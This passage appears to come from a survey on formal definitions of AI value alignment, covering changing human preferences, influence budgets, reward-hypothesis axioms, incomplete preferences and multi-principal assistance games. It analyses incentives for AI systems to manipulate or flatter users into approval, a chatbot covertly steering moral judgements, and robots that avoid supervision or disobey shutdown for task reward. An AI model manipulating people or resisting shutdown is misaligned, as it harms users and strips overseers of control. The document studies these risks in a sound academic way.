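Final reward encourages influence even more than real-time reward does. Under final reward, converting Bob is optimal with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob gives the conversion a reward of 100. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training language models on human judgements. People compare responses after reading them, so a response that flatters or misleads its reader into approval scores well. Carroll and colleagues note that the analogy depends on simplifying assumptions and that the same training can also be read as myopic.

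Using the initial reward seems safer because nothing the machine does can change the standard. One weakness is lock-in, where the machine preserves whatever preferences the person started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward, the best policy under that reward is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Relearning his reward from time to time might not help, because he would ask for the same things each time.

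The other weakness appears in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate living as a poet. Under his initial reward function, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his changed reward function assigns that life −10 per step. The same is true under natural-shift reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

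The last objective, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between the different versions of a person. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\text{inaction}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $V_\theta$ is the expected total of $R_\theta$. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by one. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because any exposure at all is a loss by his original function. The objective is more useful for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. An AI that encourages either career passes the test, and one that does nothing fails it.

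Such agreement is probably rare when preferences change greatly. The test also requires a clear definition of inaction, which is hard to give for many systems. A recommender has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Putting θ into the state

Changing preferences may not require a new kind of model. The designer could include the person's condition $\theta$ in an enlarged state $(s, \theta)$ and use one fixed reward function that depends on both parts. Every definition in the earlier sections would then apply unchanged.

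This is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective that scores whole trajectories can be turned into an ordinary MDP if the state records everything that has happened so far and the machine receives the whole score at the end. Regret is then well defined, and a planner can in principle find the best policy.

But the designer still has to say what reward the enlarged state gives. The most natural choice is to pay $R_{\theta_t}$ at step $t$, which is simply real-time reward, with all its incentives. It can even favour an action that every version of the person opposes:

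| Person's condition | AI does nothing | AI influences them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Altered | 25 | 20 |

Both reward functions score doing nothing 5 points higher than influencing the person, so this case isn't even normatively ambiguous. But scores are higher in the altered condition. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing the person at every step except the last earns 0 on the first step, 20 on each of the next eight, and 25 on the last, for a total of 185.

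Someone who thinks the altered person is better off might accept this result. They would have to assume that a score of 20 from one version of a person indicates a better outcome than a score of 5 from another, and that adding the two makes sense. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A designer who puts $\theta$ into the state may adopt them without noticing.

The rewards and transitions also don't determine which objective is right. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she will be tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob. Many people would side with the original Bob and the energetic Diana, but any rule based only on the mathematical structure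 has to treat the two cases alike.

The model of Bob then seems to leave something out, such as whether he was deceived, and a richer description would separate the two cases. But somebody would have to decide which extra facts matter and learn them from people whose views are changing. Once this has been done, the definition of ε-value alignment still works. It measures how far a policy falls short of an objective that is chosen separately.

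### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should govern how the systems do this. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and Carroll and colleagues make much the same criticism themselves. Kanwal and Tran overstate the point by claiming that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since it does not in Taylor's case.

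In their own proposal, the system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole trajectory, subject to limits on how it may change the person. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They suggest five requirements:

- The system should not set these layers against each other.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back on it.
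- The system should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third requirement is the closest to a working rule. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do. At each step, the rule measures the distance $d$ between the average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline:

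$$\Delta_t = d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

The budget $B$ limits total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the shift at any one step. If the distance between Bob's two outlooks counts as 1, converting him at the first of ten steps and keeping him converted uses 9 units, so a budget of 3 would rule it out. That budget would also rule out the personal trainer doing the same for Diana, unless the designers chose a different baseline for her.

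Because the rule compares averages, an AI that pushed a person towards one of two opposite extremes on the toss of a coin could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. Requiring later endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. The other limits would have to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and the tolerances open, and present their work as a starting point. Their approach makes it easier to see where a designer must still make value judgements.

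*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, the shape of social networks and differences between people.

### Experiments on changing what people want

A budget for influence is useful only if someone can measure influence, and recent experiments show that this is possible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then to talk with a chatbot. For half of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to move the rating towards the other end of the scale, and for the rest it talked about something else.

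| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings of the other acts hardly changed, and people found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. The sample was small. The chatbot raised low ratings and lowered high ones. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

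Unlike that chatbot, the models tested in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) were not set up to persuade. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that named no values and forbade the model to recommend a decision. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Those who talked with a model gave more priority to personal interests over social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Under a rule that adds up influence over time, such a brief shift would use far less of the budget than the one Teng and colleagues found.

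Other experiments concern the preference for AI itself, which a company might reward a system for increasing. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

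They also followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). Everyone in the study used AI, so it can't show how preferences would have changed without it. But the topics were assigned at random, and the preference for AI rose 11.6 percentage points among people given personal topics and fell 1.2 points among those given impersonal ones. The study measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study, reports in its title a related effect of AI that flatters its users.

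These results support the assumption behind DR-MDPs that a machine's actions can change what people want. They are weaker evidence that training will favour such changes, because no model in these experiments learned from the changes it caused. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by language models and clickbait as examples that fit their prediction.

If training does work this way, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) gives a reason to care how a developer measures reward. In trials with 3,534 people, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to continue with relationship-seeking AI diverged from how much they liked it, and using AI brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. Rewarding a system for the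 time people spend with it would therefore reward it for making them want to continue, even if they didn't like it more or benefit from it.

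## Is there a single human reward function to align with?

Even if a person's preferences never change, the definition of ε-value alignment requires a reward function $R$ that represents them, and some preferences have no such function.

Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They consider preferences between *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that pick a history at random. A reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

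- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some lottery between apple and chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
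- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step $t$ before two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a fixed number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. The fifth lets $u$ break down into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

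Here $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. The reward $r$ is unique except for its scale. An ordinary MDP also requires the discount factor to be the same at every step.

A sensible-looking goal can break these axioms. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants as many parcels delivered as possible, provided the average damage to her garden is at most 1.

| Plan | Average parcels | Average damage |
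|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 1 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 3 | 2 |
| Toss a coin: drive slowly or stay in | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: drive fast or stay in | 1.5 | 1 |

She prefers slow driving to fast driving, which exceeds her limit. But she prefers the coin toss that includes fast driving to the one with slow driving, since both are within the limit on average and the first delivers more. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits on averages can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

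### A task that no reward expresses

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task that no such reward can express. A robot on a grid knows only its position, and it should always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. If a reward makes always going left and always going up both optimal from every square, then left and up are both optimal moves in every square. A robot that switches between them is therefore optimal too, even though it fails the task.

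A smaller example shows that allowing some regret doesn't help. Suppose a robot lays two places at a table, and its owner wants both forks on the same side but doesn't care which. Let the rewards for putting the fork on the left and right be $a$ and $b$ at the first place, and $c$ and $d$ at the second.

| Forks | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | $a + c$ |
| Right, right | Yes | $b + d$ |
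| Left, right | No | $a + d$ |
| Right, left | No | $b + c$ |

The totals for the two acceptable layouts add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable layouts therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, so no choice of ε separates the good policies from the bad.

The usual remedy is to enlarge the state so that it records where the first fork went. A reward of 1 for matching the first fork then expresses the task. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the same point about wanting to keep a promise. A reward function can express this desire only if the state includes the promise.

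Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, such as different gardens, without having a single reward that works in all of them.

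### When a person cannot compare two options

Enlarging the state doesn't help when a person's preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good.

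Call staying A and emigrating B, and let A− be staying with slightly less money. She prefers A to A−, but can't rank either of them against B. Any real-valued reward function must do one of three things:

- If $R(A) > R(B)$, it ranks A above B.
- If $R(A) < R(B)$, it ranks B above A.
- If $R(A) = R(B)$, then $R(B) > R(A^-)$, so it ranks B above A−.

Each case attributes to her a preference she doesn't have. The third also shows how a gap in her preferences differs from indifference. If she were indifferent between A and B, making A come with a small loss of money would make her prefer B.

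Two utility functions can represent her preferences if one option counts as better than another only when it scores higher on both. Suppose she judges countries by freedom and security, and having less money slightly lowers both scores. The table adds a third country that is moderately good on both.

| Option | Freedom | Security | Does another option beat it on both? | Is it best on either? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
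| A: stay | 8 | 3 | No | Yes |
| A−: stay with less money | 7 | 2 | Yes, A | No |
| B: emigrate | 2 | 9 | No | Yes |
| C: the third country | 5 | 5 | No | No |

An option could then count as optimal if it is *undominated*, meaning that no other option is better by every utility. This rule allows A, B and C. A stricter rule would require an option to be best by at least one utility, which allows only A and B. Neither rule gives a single measure of regret. Staying has a regret of 0 by freedom and 6 by security. No option has zero regret by both, so a policy cannot align exactly with both utilities and can at most be undominated.

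A robot also has to apply this standard to whole plans. If it judged each move separately, it could take her from A to B, since B is not worse than A, and later from B to A−, since A− is not worse than B. She would end up with A−, which is plainly worse than A.

### An assistance game with several utilities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the assistance game for such a person. They first consider what happens when a robot's designers make her choose between options she can't compare. In their model, she weighs her utilities against each other, but the weights vary from one occasion to the next.

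Suppose her weight on freedom averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the rest of the weight goes to security. She chooses A over B whenever the weight on freedom exceeds 0.5, which is about two thirds of the time. She always chooses A over A−, because A is better by both utilities. A robot that assumes a single utility will treat her switches between A and B as errors. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the human's utility has no reason to defer to someone who makes errors. Forced choices can thus lead such a robot to avoid supervision by a perfectly rational person.

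Benavoli and colleagues consider this a flaw in the usual way of aligning language models, in which people must pick the better of two answers. They would let people say that they can't compare the two. In one demonstration, a program learned two hidden utilities from 100 such choices. In the rebuilt game, the robot's payoff is a list with one number for each utility. Deferring to a rational human is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human makes errors, the robot still needs to be uncertain about what the human wants, as in the original game.

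They also argue that some preferences need *non-Archimedean* utilities, in which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown command, and each task it could finish by disobeying is worth 10. With eleven tasks left, it earns more by disobeying. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make disobeying worthwhile. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot could no longer tell a good task from a bad one.

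Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options by obedience and uses task value only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, since no gain on the tasks can offset even a tiny chance of disobedience. The same strictness makes the method hard to use for most moral rules. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its ranking might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of a death. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its meaning is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

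### Uncertainty about whether a utility function exists

Benavoli and colleagues still assume that a person has definite utilities, though more than one. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) raises a more basic doubt, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for these values.

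Spizzirri argues that assistance games can't represent the possibility that a person has no single reward function. A CIRL robot is uncertain about its owner's $\theta$, but every value of $\theta$ specifies a reward function. No evidence can therefore lead the robot to conclude that its owner lacks one, and more data will only make it more confident in whichever function fits least badly.

With the weights above, she chooses A over B about 67 per cent of the time and A− over B about 38 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would predict from these figures that she chooses A over A− about 77 per cent of the time. In fact she always chooses A, so the learner's designers could detect the error by offering her that choice repeatedly.

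They could repair it by letting her errors be larger when the options are very different. Benavoli and colleagues' own formula has this form. It describes her forced choices, to a good approximation, as those of someone with a single utility and uneven errors. We may therefore be unable to tell from forced choices whether she has one utility or two. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the related point that choosing Lisbon over Barcelona looks the same whether someone preferred Lisbon or simply had to go somewhere. Asking people whether they can compare the options provides evidence about which is true.

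Keeping several utilities doesn't fully satisfy Spizzirri either. A machine must eventually choose one undominated policy, whether by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. A single arbitrary choice seems acceptable, since it goes against none of the person's preferences. Repeated choices are harder to justify, because a machine that always resolves hard choices in favour of security is in effect applying a weighting the person never accepted.

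Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than anyone's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that the standards for a role can be just as hard to compare. An assistant that should be kind and honest may not always be able to be both. Replacing the reward function with standards therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it may make the conflict easier to see.

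### Treating the reward as a model

A defender of the definition can reply that $R$ is a modelling device, to be judged by whether it predicts the choices a person endorses after thinking them over, and that nobody needs to have a reward function in their head. Abel and colleagues similarly treat reward as a language for conveying a task to a machine, and leave open what a task is. Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence of human irrationality in much the same way, by distinguishing the goals people can express from how they pursue them.

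The reply works well for the delivery robot. Its owner doesn't consciously assign −5 to a flower cell, but if that number predicts which route she would approve of in each garden, a robot with low regret will serve her well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They regard utility functions as at best approximate, but acknowledge that a compact function is far more practical than a list of comparisons between every possible future. Such a list would be enormous and offer little guidance in new situations.

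Treating $R$ as a model also weakens a proof of alignment. Zero regret then shows only that a policy is best according to the model, which ranks options even where the person has no ranking. Suppose a designer handles the hard choice between countries by setting $R(A) = R(B)$. If the woman then loses a little money, a robot that manages her affairs will calculate that she should emigrate. A better design would leave that decision to her, but the robot would have to identify the gaps in her preferences.

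The reply is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly consider reward learning suitable only where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Most people will walk a few extra steps to avoid damaging a flower bed, but many would resist trading political freedom for other things they value.

### Several people and one robot

Most machines affect more than one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to $N$ people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises

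$$R = W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$$

where $W$ is a rule for combining the rewards. It might add them up or take the lowest, and these rules can disagree. Suppose three people share the garden with the three-step detour. Ana has weights of −1 for path steps and −5 for flowers, while Ben and Cleo dislike path steps equally but don't care about flowers.

| Route | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
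| Round | −3 | −3 | −3 | −9 | −3 |
| Through | −6 | −1 | −1 | −8 | −6 |

A robot that cuts through is exactly aligned if $W$ is the sum, but has a regret of 3 if $W$ is the lowest reward. Even perfect knowledge of all three people wouldn't determine which rule is right.

Another problem with the sum is that it depends on the scale of each person's rewards. Multiplying Ana's weights by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but the sums become −36 for going round and −62 for cutting through, so the robot should now go round. To use the sum, a designer must decide how one person's units compare with another's. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards for all the options add up to 1. Someone who hardly cares about the outcome then counts as much as someone who cares deeply.

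Combining rewards also gives people a reason to mislead the robot, because it maximises the combined reward while each person wants more of their own. Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that two people demonstrate. Ana likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 22, so honest demonstrations lead to 20. If Ben demonstrates 26 instead, the robot sets the heating to 22. Ana can then demonstrate 10 and bring the average down to 18.

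A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how far better rules can prevent this. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to robots that learn from demonstrations, when people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards. If a rule involves no chance and always gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either one person dictates the result or only two results are possible. Allowing chance adds little, since a rule with this property must then be a random mixture of similarly limited rules.

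Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that a person can quickly compute a demonstration that misleads a common form of IRL. They compare this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

Their remedy is to have people give demonstrations whose outcomes affect them. If Ben has to sit in a room at 26 degrees while the robot watches, exaggerating makes him less comfortable. Let $\beta$ be how much the demonstration counts compared with what the robot does later, and suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if $\beta > M$, everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do. For a single choice, this is because a person who lies loses at least $\beta$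 during the demonstration and gains at most $M$ afterwards. Smaller values of $\beta$ also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from 1/3 when $\beta$ is 0 to 1/9 when it is 1. The drawback is that people must already be able to get much of what they want without the robot.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Honest people may still need a great deal of communication to agree with a machine. Aran Nayebi models alignment as a conversation in which $N$ agents, human or artificial, exchange messages until they probably agree, to within ε, about each of $M$ objectives. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

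$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. The bound doubles when the number of objectives doubles, and quadruples when the number of agents doubles. Nayebi considers the number of objectives the more serious obstacle, because machines need to agree with people but not necessarily with one another, and the bound then grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

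The bound gets worse if the objectives depend on many details of the world. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, it grows in proportion to $MN^2D$, where $D$ is the number of states the agents must distinguish. The railway junction with 20 switches has more than a million such states. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the work required in the worst case can grow exponentially with $D$ when rare events matter.

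These results don't show that people lack a common reward function. A particular set of objectives may be much easier to agree on than in the worst case, and a language model may pick up much of the necessary information from its training data. Nayebi recommends aligning machines with a few objectives that nearly everyone accepts, such as preserving human control, and ranking these lexicographically above the machine's task.

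Some researchers who study trust between people and robots define alignment without assuming a true reward function. For example, Shreyas Bhat and colleagues gave a person and a robot separate reward functions for a task in which they searched a town for threats, and studied how trust and team performance changed when the robot adopted the person's function. Alignment in these studies is a match between the two functions, so the researchers don't have to decide which is correct. Judging whether the team searched the town well requires a separate standard.
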